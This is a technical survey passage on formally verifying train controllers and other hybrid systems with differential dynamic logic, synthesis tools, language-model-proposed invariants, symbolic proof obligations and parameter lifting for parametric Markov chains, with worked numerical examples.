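The controllability condition is (v² − d²)/2b ≤ e − p. The left side is the distance in metres the train needs to slow from v to d, and the right side is the distance it has available. When d = 0, this is the flat-track invariant. A train that violates the condition will break the speed limit even under full braking, so Platzer and Quesel used the condition as their candidate invariant.

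Next they put the controller back one part at a time, left its decisions open, and worked out what each part must do to keep the train controllable. For a radio block controller that replaces an old authority (e₀, d₀) with a new one (e, d), the answer is

```
d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀)
```

If the old authority allowed 20 m/s beyond e₀ and the new one requires a stop, the new stopping point has to be at least 200 m beyond e₀. If the old authority already required a stop at e₀, the radio block controller can't move the stopping point closer to the train, though it can still send an emergency message. The condition does not include the train's position or speed, because radio messages may arrive late or not at all and the radio block controller can't rely on having either value.

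For the protection unit, Platzer and Quesel first proved that some safe value of SB always exists. To find out which values are safe, they considered a train that accelerates as hard as it can for a full ε seconds just before it reaches the braking point. The decomposition then gives

```
SB ≥ (v² − d²)/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)
```

With the flat-track values (v = 20 m/s, A = b = 1 m/s², ε = 1 s) and d = 0, the first term is 200 m. The second is 2 × 20.5 = 41 m, because the train covers 20.5 m while gaining 1 m/s and another 20.5 m while losing it. The total is again 241 m, and multiplying out the brackets shows that this formula and the flat-track guard are identical when d = 0. If the train only has to slow to d = 10 m/s, the first term drops to 150 m and the total to 191 m.

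### Conditions that are exactly right

A rule that always starts braking a kilometre early would also be safe at these speeds, but it would waste track. Platzer and Quesel proved that their conditions are sharp, meaning that every violation leads to a concrete counterexample. Suppose an engineer sets SB to 240 m for the train just described. With 240.5 m left, the protection unit does not intervene, and the train may accelerate. If it does, one second later it is moving at 21 m/s with 220 m left, but it needs 220.5 m to stop.

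How sharp the condition is depends on what information the controller can use. The protection unit compares the remaining distance with SB, without using the acceleration chosen by the speed supervisor. If it could use that acceleration, and the value were only 0.2 m/s², a remaining distance of about 224 m would be enough. The condition on new authorities is exact only when it has to cover every train that could have obeyed the old authority. An authority that violates it may be harmless to a train still 5 km away, but a radio block controller can't rely on that distance when the train's position is uncertain.

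Conditions can also be so strict that a system is safe only because nothing moves. To rule this out, Platzer and Quesel proved that a train can reach any point on the track if the radio block controller grants suitable authorities. They also covered proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard technique that sets the acceleration from the current speed error and the accumulated past error. They showed that a simpler controller, which can set any acceleration between −b and A, can reproduce every movement of the PI-controlled train, and separately proved that the protected train is safe with PI control.

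Their last extension adds disturbances such as wind and friction. The actual acceleration may lie anywhere between a − l and a + u, where a is the command. To cover the worst case, the formula replaces b with b − u and A with A + u throughout. It doesn't include l because slowing down more than intended does no harm here. With u = 0.1 m/s², the braking point moves from 241 to 268 m. The resulting formula is the adaptive train's guard with θ = 1 and φ⁺ = u, but with u fixed.

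The equation of motion cannot be solved without knowing how the disturbance varies over time, so the proof instead uses a differential invariant, which is a condition we can show is preserved by looking only at rates of change.

Platzer and Quesel did all this in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for dL. They had proved one property of the system in 2008. Their technical report *European Train Control System* (2009) gives the new total as 13, though the published results cover the 12 below.

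| Property | Human interactions | Time (s) | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability condition is exact | 0 | 1.3 | 14 |
| Permitted new authorities keep trains controllable | 0 | 1.7 | 42 |
| Condition on new authorities is exact | 0 | 2.2 | 42 |
| Some safe SB always exists | 8 | 133.4 | 229 |
| Formula for SB is exact | 0 | 86.8 | 52 |
| Completed protocol is safe | 0 | 249.9 | 153 |
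| Trains can reach every point on the track | 4 | 27.3 | 166 |
| Simpler controller can reproduce PI control | 19 | 766.2 | 301 |
| Protocol with PI control is safe | 16 | 509.0 | 183 |
| Controllability condition is exact with disturbances | 0 | 5.6 | 37 |
| Formula for SB is exact with disturbances | 2 | 34.6 | 78 |
| Protocol with disturbances is safe | 5 | 389.9 | 88 |

The twelve proofs took about 37 minutes of computing time and 54 interactions. Longer proofs were not always slower. Proving that trains can reach every point took 166 steps but only 27 seconds, while the 52 steps for the SB formula took 87 seconds because their arithmetic was harder. The interaction counts understate the human work because someone also had to decide which part of the controller to add next and which worst case to examine.

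### Filling in the blanks automatically

Kabra and colleagues automated much of that work in CESAR. The engineer supplies a control program that includes the assumptions, the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety property, but leaves the invariant and the guard on each action blank. An invariant that is never true would be a valid answer, since a system with no permitted starting states can't fail. CESAR therefore looks for the largest invariant it can find, and then for the most permissive guards.

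CESAR treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses the actions, while the environment decides how soon the controller gets its next turn and how many turns there are. The largest possible invariant is the set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe however long the game lasts. Since the game has no fixed end, CESAR can't find this set by playing the game through. It instead makes the game harder for the controller until the set of winning states can be computed. Any state from which the controller wins the harder game is also safe in the original.

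In the first version of the harder game, the controller must pick one action and keep it forever. For the train this means braking, so a single stretch of braking replaces the endless loop, and decomposition gives the familiar invariant and guard. A robot that can move only left or down, at constant speed, through a corridor with a corner needs more than one action. Moving down forever is safe in the vertical arm but hits a wall in the horizontal one. When CESAR allows one change of action, the horizontal arm becomes safe too, provided the robot travels less than the corridor's width between decisions, so that it can't miss the turning. CESAR keeps allowing more changes until they add no new safe states or it reaches a preset limit. A car that has to circle a track at constant speed forever needs infinitely many changes, so this approach can't find its full safe region.

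CESAR also solves the game from the environment's side to test whether an invariant is the largest possible. The invariant passes if the environment can force a violation from every state outside it. This fills a gap in the earlier sharpness argument for the train. Platzer and Quesel had shown that a train outside the controllable region overruns even when it brakes, but hadn't formally ruled out that some mixture of braking and accelerating might prevent the overrun. Kabra and colleagues compare two copies of the train, one that always brakes and one that may do anything, and prove that the braking copy is never worse off.

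CESAR solved all eight of its benchmark problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X, KeYmaera's successor, confirmed every solution. Six of the solutions are optimal, though the researchers carried out the optimality tests by hand. The other two problems, a parachutist and a steering robot, have equations of motion that CESAR can't solve exactly, so it uses safe approximations. The main obstacle to larger problems is quantifier elimination, whose running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

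CESAR also requires a fixed template in which the controller gets a turn at least every T seconds. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its method accepts any program in differential game logic, which extends dL with choices by two opposing players. The method works backwards from the end of the program and gives each part a formula describing states from which the controller can still win the rest. When it reaches a loop, it guesses an invariant, usually by replacing the loop with a simpler program. It checks the guess afterwards, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce an unsafe result.

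The 2025 method solved CESAR's eight problems. It also solved five new ones that CESAR could not handle, taking 21 to 233 seconds on each. In one of the new problems, a car follows another that may brake suddenly. In another, a train's controller chooses when to intervene, and the model must rule out "winning" by intervening infinitely often in a finite time.

The method solved 17 of 25 quadcopter problems with fixed parameter values and randomly placed obstacles, and ran out of time on the other eight. NYCS, a numerical tool, solved all 25, but it needs a new calculation for each set of parameter values, while a symbolic solution covers them all at once. The numerical tool is the better choice when the parameter values are known and the geometry is awkward.

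### From numerical sets to proofs

Numerical tools are fast, but they round their results, and nobody has verified their highly optimised code. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tool to find the control envelope and then uses dL to check it. The input is a system with concrete numbers: its equations of motion, the limits on its states and commands, the size of the disturbances and the time between decisions.

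The numerical tool searches for a robust control invariant set. From any state in this set, some command must return the system to the set by the next decision and keep it in the safe region until then. The tool represents the set as a zonotope, which contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, each scaled by any factor from −1 to 1. Two such vectors in a plane give a parallelogram.

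The certification starts with a general theorem in dL, which reduces safety for all time to showing that the system stays in the safe region throughout a single control cycle and is back in the invariant set at the end. A Taylor model then bounds the motion during that cycle to within a proved error of a polynomial. The last step is to show that the zonotope of reachable states fits inside the required one. Quantifier elimination is too slow for this because the zonotopes usually have ten to twenty vectors, so an ordinary floating-point program finds a witness, which describes how to build the inner zonotope from the vectors of the outer one. KeYmaera X only has to check the witness, and a small built-in margin absorbs the rounding errors.

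Hellwig and colleagues applied the pipeline to a 1 kg mass pushed along a line and to a two-variable model of a jet engine. For both, they checked the final containment by eye on a plot and noted that their theorem could supply a formal proof. The Taylor model they give for the mass also seems to omit the disturbance. Its error bound for the velocity after one 0.1-second cycle is 0.0000001 m/s, but a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² can change the velocity by 0.01 m/s in that time. The general theorems are firmer results than the two examples, which are not complete certificates.

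The pipeline also does not produce a parametric proof, because the mass is fixed at 1 kg and the envelope holds only for that value. One could add the mass as a state variable that never changes, but each unknown handled this way adds a dimension to the numerical problem.

### Language models that propose invariants

Finding an invariant takes insight, but a theorem prover can check a proposed one mechanically. Language models are therefore useful for proposing invariants, even if many are wrong, as long as the prover rejects the wrong ones.

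*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically. GPT-5 reads the formula to be proved and writes a proof script, including any invariants the proof needs. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails. GPT-5 then summarises the findings so far and tries again.

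This loop proved all five theorems, within a limit of eight runs and 24 dollars of model calls per problem. The actual cost was about 6 to 16 dollars. When the model received the full history of failed attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. One of the five theorems, about a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. All the proofs keep the physical constants as symbols, so they hold for whole families of systems.

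In a harder version of the task, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the starting conditions and asked for a complete control envelope. The model proposed formulas for the loops, choices and differential equations, and could revise an earlier guess when a later check failed. It solved four of the five problems, while the 2025 method for hybrid games solved none. The model solved two when it could not deliberately backtrack or call the proof-writing loop.

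One of the five problems is a train with rolling resistance and an air brake whose force builds up gradually. The researchers helped the model by telling it in plain language to look for the case where continuous braking suffices even without the air brake and the resistance. This reduces the physics to the ordinary braking distance. The resulting envelope is safe, but it isn't sharp in Platzer and Quesel's sense because it leaves out the braking force the air brake could add.

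Larger benchmarks exist for barrier certificates, which are functions that are non-negative on the starting states, negative on the unsafe ones, and constrained so that no motion can cross from one side to the other. The region where such a function is non-negative is an invariant. *BarrierBench* (2025) provides 100 systems for testing whether language models can find these functions, and 68 of the systems also need a controller. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to 105 problems in safety and stability. A model first proposes a certificate. Each condition then goes either to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that violate it, or to the proof assistant Lean, for which a second model-driven agent writes the proof.

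In one example, the model proposed the unit circle as the boundary between safe and unsafe states. SMT solvers confirmed three of the four conditions within seconds, but the last contained a cosine over an unbounded plane, and the solver stopped after 30 seconds without a result. The agent proved that condition in Lean on its third attempt.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 problems, or 77%. With single proposals and no feedback, it verified 63. It verified 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean, so using both helped. It verified 66 of the 80 systems from the literature and 15 of the 25 harder ones that Cao and colleagues had added. Five earlier tools could handle 51 of the systems between them. They verified 19, but only 11 of those certificates passed a check against the exact conditions, compared with 40 for LLM2Cert. Some of the earlier tools had relaxed the conditions, for example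 by leaving out a small region around the equilibrium.

Language models do not always outperform other methods. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with FOSSIL 2.0, which trains a small neural network as the certificate.

| Number of state variables | Language model | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 95.2% |
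| 3 | 61.6% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 24.3% |

The older approach does better than the language model on small systems and worse on larger ones. The model is also much faster on the larger ones, taking 4 seconds instead of 35 with five variables. It still fails on half of those systems, even though it gets ten attempts with different settings and needs only one valid certificate to succeed.

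These percentages measure how often a tool finds some valid certificate. Cao and colleagues state that they verify the region a candidate defines and do not try to enlarge it. A tiny region can pass the check just as a large one can, but a train confined to a tiny region could hardly move. The tests also do not check the requirement, specific to adaptive systems, that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into one the invariant excludes. Neither Kabra and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues have measured how often a language model can find an invariant that meets this requirement.

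## Prove safety for the whole family without checking each member

An invariant is only a candidate until someone proves it for every train in the model family. Checking trains one by one won't work, because the family has infinitely many members. Feng and colleagues instead reduce safety to four formulas about a single control cycle and leave every unknown and bound symbolic. Each formula is a proof obligation, meaning that the formula must be proved for the safety claim to hold.

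### Four obligations

```
Sufficiency:   Assum ∧ GBound ∧ Inv → Safe
Preservation:  Assum ∧ Bound ∧ Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv
Availability:  Assum ∧ Bound ∧ Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true
Monotonicity:  if Inv holds, it still holds after any bound tightens
```

Assum stands for the assumptions about constants and unknowns, such as θ > 0. Bound means that all the current bounds are correct, and GBound means the same for the global bounds only. The formula `⟨Ctrl⟩ true` means that at least one action passes the controller's tests.

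Suppose the train starts a cycle inside the invariant. New measurements may tighten the bounds, but by monotonicity the train stays inside. By availability, the controller has a permitted action, and by preservation the invariant still holds after the controller acts and the train moves. The next cycle therefore starts inside the invariant, so the argument covers a journey of any length. It also covers every moment within a cycle, because the plant may stop after any time up to T. Sufficiency then gives x ≤ e at each of those moments, using only the global bounds.

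The standard dL rule for loops, which Platzer describes in the 2019 overview, also requires the invariant to be true at the start. That depends on the first set of bounds, which nobody knows when the proof is written. Feng and colleagues therefore make this requirement a condition of their safety theorem instead of a fifth obligation.

### What goes wrong without each one

**Sufficiency.** The flat-track invariant requires the guaranteed braking rate θ⁻B − φ⁺ to be positive. Suppose an engineer omits this requirement and the controller knows only that θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.6. With B = 1 m/s², the guaranteed braking rate is −0.1 m/s². At 20 m/s, the "braking distance" v²/2(θ⁻B − φ⁺) is −2,000 m, so a train already 2 km past e satisfies the weakened invariant. Trying to prove sufficiency would expose the mistake.

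The guard that Feng and colleagues print for the flat-track adaptive train fails the preservation obligation because it uses θ⁺ even for braking commands. Suppose θ is between 0.5 and 1.5, φ is at most 0.1, and the train is moving at 20 m/s with 500 m left. If the agent proposes −0.4 m/s², the guard predicts an acceleration of −0.5 m/s² and accepts. If θ is really 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the acceleration is only −0.1 m/s². One second later the train needs 495 m to stop but has 480 m, so it stops 15 m past e even under full braking. Feng and colleagues use this train to introduce their notation, and it is not one of the case studies whose obligations they proved.

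**Availability.** If no action passes its test, the controller has no runs, and every claim about "all runs" is trivially true. For example, if the braking branch is deleted from the controller for known brakes, then at 20 m/s with 220 m left, acceleration fails its test and no other action is available. Preservation still holds trivially, but a real train that keeps rolling at 20 m/s passes e after 11 seconds. Proving availability usually means naming an action that always passes, such as full braking, which can then serve as the fallback.

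**Monotonicity.** Suppose an engineer wants to let trains with responsive brakes run faster, and adds a speed limit of 20θ⁺ m/s to the invariant and the guard, when the limit should have used θ⁻. While θ⁺ is 1.5, the limit is 30 m/s, so a train is allowed to move at 28 m/s. A measurement then lowers θ⁺ to 1.1, and the limit falls to 22 m/s. The new measurement has put the train outside the invariant, where the other obligations provide no guarantee.

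For the robot that has to cross a river at night, the invariant grows, as it should, when the robot learns more about where the bridge is. The bridge extends W = 1 m to either side of an unknown centre. If the robot knows that the centre is between 2 and 3.4 m along the bank, the strip that is certainly bridge runs from 2.4 to 3 m. Once the bounds tighten to 2.5 and 3 m, the strip runs from 2 to 3.5 m and contains the old one. No strip is certain while the bounds are more than 2 m apart.

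The formulas that Feng and colleagues list under "monotonicity" for their case studies only check that a correct bound stays correct when loosened. The list has no separate check that the invariants improve as bounds tighten, but this is easy to see from the invariants.

### A braking distance for an unknown slope

The sloping track is harder because its unknown is the function f, which never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre. The controller has only the helper variable y, an upper bound on f at the train's current position. How much track does the train need to stop?

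The answer seems circular. The braking distance depends on how steep the track ahead is, but how much of that track matters depends on the braking distance. Feng and colleagues get out of the circle by starting with a crude estimate. The train always slows by at least B − F under full braking, so it stops within v²/2(B − F). Over that distance f can rise by at most k times the distance. This gives a better limit on f for the whole stopping manoeuvre, which we can call M, and a better braking distance. The invariant is

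```
v ≥ 0
y ≥ f(x)
x + v²/2(B − M) ≤ e,   where M = min(F, y + k·v²/2(B − F))
```

The minimum is there because f can't exceed F even when the other expression does.

With F = 0.3 m/s², k = 0.0005 m/s² per metre, B = 1 m/s² and y = 0.05 m/s² again, and the train moving at 20 m/s, the crude distance is 400/1.4 = 286 m. Over that distance, f can rise by 0.143 m/s², so M is 0.193 m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.807 m/s² instead of 0.7 m/s², and the train needs 248 m to stop, which is 38 m less than if the slope at its present position were unknown.

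The guard for accelerating applies the same formula to the worst situation the train could be in after T seconds. With A = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train could have covered 20.65 m by then and be moving at 21.3 m/s, and y would have grown slightly. Accelerating requires 312 m, compared with 345 m if the controller knows only F.

The invariant is safe but not sharp in Platzer and Quesel's sense. On the worst track the assumptions allow, f starts at 0.05 and rises by k every metre. The train would stop on that track after about 224 m, because it meets the steepest part only at the end, whereas the invariant uses the final steepness for the whole manoeuvre. An exact braking distance would contain a square root, which would complicate the formulas to be proved.

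### Proving things about motion without solving it

For a train on flat track, one can solve the equations of motion and eliminate the time t. This is impossible on the sloping track, because one cannot solve v' = a + f(x) without knowing f.

The differential invariant rule works without solving the equations of motion. To prove that p ≥ q stays true while a system moves, it is enough to prove that p ≥ q holds at the start and that p' ≥ q' holds throughout. The prover calculates p' and q' with the ordinary rules for derivatives, then replaces x', v' and y' with the right-hand sides of the equations of motion. The resulting formula is about the current state and does not contain time.

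*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) illustrates this with a point that moves according to x' = y and y' = −x. The point travels in a circle, and its exact position involves sines and cosines. But we can prove in one line, without trigonometry, that x² + y² never falls below its starting value. Its derivative is 2xx' + 2yy', and substituting the equations of motion gives 2xy − 2yx, which is zero.

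It is a mistake to assume p ≥ q while proving p' ≥ q', even though ordinary induction assumes the claim for the current step. Platzer gives the example of x' = 1 and y' = y with the claim −(x − y)² ≥ 0, which is true only if x = y. The derivative of the left side is −2(x − y)(1 − y), which is zero if we assume x = y. With the faulty rule, we could conclude that x and y stay equal forever. But if both start at 0, x is 1 after a second and y is still 0.

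### The braking case, step by step

The preservation proof for the sloping track has two cases, one where the controller brakes and one where it accelerates. Feng and colleagues prove the braking case in four steps. We write y₀ and v₀ for the values of y and v at the start of the cycle, and M₀ for the resulting value of M.

**Step 1: y stays at or above f(x).** This still holds after the controller updates y, because the old y and the new local bound are both correct upper bounds. While the train moves, y grows at the rate kv and, by the chain rule, f(x) changes at the rate f'(x)·v. The differential invariant rule therefore requires

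```
kv ≥ f'(x)·v
```

Since v is never negative, this follows from f'(x) ≤ k, which is true because f is k-Lipschitz. (A track whose gradient has a sharp corner has no f'(x) there, but the result still holds because f can't rise by more than k per metre.)

**Step 2: the limit on f ahead never gets worse.** The quantity to watch is y + k·v²/2(B − F). During braking y grows, but the crude braking distance shrinks. The derivative of the sum is

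```
kv + k·v·v'/(B − F)
```

This is zero or negative if v' ≤ −(B − F). Under full braking v' = −B + f(x), so the condition is equivalent to f(x) ≤ F, which is one of the assumptions. The limit therefore never rises above its starting value.

**Step 3: the train stops in time if M is held at its initial value, M₀.** M changes during the motion, so a formula containing it would be messy to differentiate. The proof therefore uses the constant M₀ and shows that x + v²/2(B − M₀) never increases. The derivative of this sum, v + v·v'/(B − M₀), is zero or negative if v' ≤ −(B − M₀), or equivalently if f(x) ≤ M₀. This holds because f(x) is at most F by assumption and at most y by step 1, and y never exceeds y₀ + k·v₀²/2(B − F) by step 2. The sum is at most e at the start, by the invariant, so it stays at most e.

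**Step 4.** By step 2, the current M is at most M₀, so replacing M₀ with M in the formula cannot lower the braking rate or lengthen the braking distance. Therefore x + v²/2(B − M) ≤ e also holds, which completes the braking case.

We can follow these quantities for a train that starts at 20 m/s with y = 0.05, on a track where f is 0.05 everywhere. The controller brakes continuously and receives no better bound while braking.

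| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance covered (m) | y | M | Distance needed to stop (m) | Covered + needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.193 | 248 | 248 |
| 5 | 15.25 | 88 | 0.094 | 0.177 | 141 | 229 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 152.5 | 0.126 | 0.166 | 66 | 219 |
| 20 | 1 | 210 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.6 | 211 |

The controller's uncertainty about the slope at its own position grows, so y triples. M falls anyway because the stretch of track that still matters gets shorter. The last column also falls, and a train that had 248 m at the start has more room than it needs throughout.

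The acceleration case starts with the same argument for y. The differential invariant rule then shows that after t seconds the speed is at most v₀ + (A + F)t. This bounds how far the train has gone, which in turn bounds y. The required distance grows with all three quantities, so it is enough for the invariant to hold when each of them is as large as it can be after T seconds, which the guard checks.

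### Why the proof doesn't grow with the family

The braking proof has four steps whether the railway has one hill or a thousand. Several design choices make this possible.

The most important technique is to use bounds on which the formulas depend monotonically. A higher θ always shortens the flat-track train's braking distance, so a proof for the lower bound θ⁻ covers every θ above it. This saves even more work when the unknown is a function. In the aircraft case study, the intruder's altitude is an unknown function of time, but the invariant uses only the highest and lowest altitudes it could have when the two aircraft meet. The method works only if the worst case lies at an end of the interval. A crane's load may swing most at a medium rope length, when its natural frequency matches the motor's, and checking only the shortest and longest ropes would miss this. One would then have to split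 the interval into smaller regions or find a bound on the swing itself.

A symbolic proof also removes the need to check a table of cases. For the adaptive train on flat track, the table would have to cover the remaining distance, the speed and three bounds. With 100 values for each, it would have 10 billion entries, and someone would still have to prove safety between them. Platzer points out that the dL rule for solvable motion solves the equations once with symbolic starting values, because one could hardly solve them separately for uncountably many numerical ones.

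Splitting the claim keeps each proof small. In dL, `[α ∪ β]P` is equivalent to `[α]P ∧ [β]P`, so preservation splits into one proof about braking and another about accelerating. Induction on an invariant covers any number of control cycles with a proof about one, whereas unrolling the loop a thousand times would prove safety for only a thousand cycles. If the railway buys a different speed sensor, the four obligations stay proved as long as the model of the train is unchanged.

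The helper variable y turns a fact about an unknown function into an inequality between two numbers. The starting values in M₀ help in a similar way. Each step of the braking proof also becomes an assumption for the steps after it, a technique that Platzer calls a differential cut. In standard logic, lemmas can make proofs much shorter, but Gentzen showed in the 1930s that they are never necessary. Platzer proved that this isn't true for differential equations. With differential invariants as the basic rule, some true properties can be proved only with cuts, and some need extra variables as well as cuts.

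The proofs also contain no probabilities. Each bound is a plain inequality, and a separate statistical argument covers the chance that it is wrong, so the ordinary dL tools are enough. Platzer's survey describes another logic for systems that move randomly, in which formulas are not simply true or false.

Finally, all of this work happens before deployment, because a theorem prover may need minutes for a formula that the train has to act on within a second. At run time, the controller only has to put the current numbers into the guard and check an inequality. Feng and colleagues contrast this with methods that analyse safety while the system is running, most of which look only a limited time ahead.

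### When a computer can decide the obligations

For some specifications, an algorithm can settle every obligation without human help. Feng and colleagues give two conditions: the specification has no unknown functions, and every differential equation has a polynomial solution. The flat-track train meets both. Its acceleration is constant within a cycle, so its position is a quadratic polynomial in t. The robot at the river also meets them, because it moves in a straight line between decisions.

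The obligations then reduce to real arithmetic, which means formulas built from polynomials, inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". Tarski showed that quantifier elimination can decide every such formula. Given the question whether some x satisfies ax² + bx + c = 0, for example, it returns a condition without x:

```
(a ≠ 0 ∧ b² − 4ac ≥ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ (b ≠ 0 ∨ c = 0))
```

This one condition answers the question for all values of a, b and c.

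According to Platzer, the amount of computation in the worst case is doubly exponential in the number of times the formula alternates between "for all" and "there is". In a doubly exponential function such as 2^(2^n), raising n by one squares the result, so the values for n from 2 to 5 are 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. Availability contains such an alternation when commands are continuous, since for every state there has to be a command that passes the guard. An expert can often remove the alternation by naming a suitable command, so the prover only has to check that the command works.

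KeYmaera X passes its arithmetic to Mathematica or the solver Z3. For some formulas, it can check a polynomial witness instead of relying on them, but in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity. Platzer calls more scalable methods for nonlinear arithmetic an important future challenge.

The sloping track is outside the decidable case because f(x) isn't a polynomial. The assumption about k covers all pairs of positions, so an expert has to choose which pairs to use. Suppose the controller has established an upper bound on f at an earlier position and needs one at its current position. The expert applies the assumption to those two positions. The two values of f can then be treated as ordinary real numbers, so the remaining arithmetic is decidable.

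For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can prove every true safety claim. Platzer's results show that the difficulty lies in the differential equations. Every valid dL formula follows from facts about them, so combining discrete decisions with continuous motion adds no further obstacle in principle.

### How much work it took

Feng and colleagues tested the framework on four case studies. Two of them, both about trains on sloping track, share the same obligations, so there were three sets to prove.

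| Specification | Four model obligations | Obligations about measurements | Total | Needed substantial guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on sloping track | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Robot at the river | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 4 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| All | 12 | 20 | 32 | 5 |

KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 proof obligations automatically or with trivial help, such as a single term to substitute for the variable in a "there is" statement. An experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. One of the five is the train's preservation obligation, which contains the braking proof above. The other four are for the aircraft, whose specification has unknown functions for the intruder's altitude and vertical speed. The robot meets both conditions for decidability, and none of its obligations needed substantial guidance. Rechecking all the finished proofs takes about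 two minutes on a laptop.

These figures leave out much of the work, since they don't include the time spent writing the specifications or finding the invariants. The estimate of an hour is also for people who already know the tool well. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that learning to model such systems formally and prove things about them takes effort. But the proofs don't have to be repeated for each new track, because the same seven obligations cover every track that satisfies the assumptions.

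## Certify a whole region of parameters automatically

For the sloping track, an expert had to find the invariant and guide the prover. When a model has finitely many states, or only a few continuous variables, a program can often certify a box of parameter values without an expert. The certificate covers only that box, whereas a symbolic proof covers every value the assumptions allow.

### Chains with unknown probabilities

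A Markov chain is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities for moving from one to another. In a parametric Markov chain, some of these probabilities are expressions in unknown parameters, such as p or 1 − p. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) gives the example of a circuit whose designers don't yet know how often its gates will fail, and want to find which gate failure rates keep the circuit's probability of failure below 30%. A parametric Markov decision process also lets a controller choose between actions.

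A region is a set of parameter values, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Verifying a region means proving that a claim holds for every value in it.

Suppose a radio block controller orders a train to stop, and an outdated all-clear follows. The link loses each message with the same unknown probability p. The train is misled if it misses the stop order and then receives the all-clear:

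```
start:            p → order missed     1 − p → not misled
order missed:     1 − p → misled       p → not misled
```

The probability of misleading the train is p(1 − p). This formula is the chain's solution function, which gives the exact probability of reaching a target state for every parameter value.

Loops make the function more complicated. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability x and otherwise to failure, while state 2 leads back to state 1 with probability y and otherwise to the target. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching the target from the two states, then

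```
q₁ = x·q₂
q₂ = y·q₁ + (1 − y)
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = x(1 − y)/(1 − xy). A program can eliminate the states of a larger chain one by one in the same way. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) describes how an SMT solver can then search the region for parameter values that violate the claim. If the solver proves that none exist, the region is verified.

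The difficulty is the size of the function, which can be a ratio of exponentially large polynomials (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, 2025). For example, the probability that 20 components with different failure rates x₁, …, x₂₀ all work is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₂₀), which has 1,048,576 terms when multiplied out. The factored form is short, but adding up the probabilities of many routes often gives a sum that can't be factored this way.

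Probably no fast method works for every chain. Jansen and colleagues report that finding parameter values that satisfy a claim is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. This is true even for chains without loops whose only expressions have the form x or 1 − x. Verifying a region is the reverse problem of showing that no value in it violates the claim. For chains with a fixed number of parameters, the problem takes only polynomial time.

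### Letting each state choose its own value

Parameter lifting avoids the solution function altogether. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, introduced it with the following steps.

1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter, and let the copies take different values within the region.
2. Restrict each copy to the two ends of its interval.
3. Treat the choice between the ends as a choice of action. The chain becomes a Markov decision process without parameters, and a standard algorithm can find the highest probability of reaching the target.
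4. If this probability is within the limit, the claim holds for the whole region. Otherwise, test some individual values for a violation, or split the region and repeat.

Because of the first step, the algorithm may fail to certify a safe region, but it will never certify an unsafe one. All the copies have the same value in a real chain, so the algorithm considers every real chain.

The second step is valid because the probability of reaching the target has its maximum at one end of the interval. With every other state's copy of the parameter held fixed, let f be the probability of reaching the target from one state without returning to it, and g the probability of returning before reaching the target. The total probability of reaching the target is f + gf + g²f + …, which equals f/(1 − g). Both f and g are linear in this state's copy of the parameter, and a ratio of two linear expressions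 either never falls or never rises across the interval, so its maximum is at one end. This proof works only if no transition contains a power such as p².

In the radio example, suppose that p is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the claim is that the link misleads the train with probability at most 0.3. The worst case uses p = 0.6 in the starting state, to make the first loss as likely as possible, and p = 0.4 in the next state, so that the all-clear arrives with probability 0.6. The result is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is above 0.3, so the proof fails. No real link behaves like this, because it would have to lose 60% of stop orders but only 40% of all-clears.

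Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem.

| Values of p | Highest chance of losing the order | Highest chance of receiving the all-clear | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Both halves meet the limit, so the claim holds for every p between 0.4 and 0.6. The true maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5.

Tighter claims take more splitting to prove. Proving "at most 0.26" by repeated halving takes 23 checks and ends with 12 pieces. "At most 0.25" is also true, but no number of splits can prove it, because a piece of width w that ends at 0.5 gives a bound of 0.25 + w/2. Testing p = 0.5 refutes "at most 0.24".

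When the model also has actions, lifting turns it into a game between a controller, which chooses the actions, and an opponent, which chooses the ends of the intervals. If both try to violate the claim and it still holds, then it holds for every policy the model allows, which corresponds to a control envelope. If the controller instead tries to satisfy the claim and succeeds against the opponent, the program has found one policy that works for every parameter value in the region, which is what a controller needs when it doesn't know p.

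### The first scaling results

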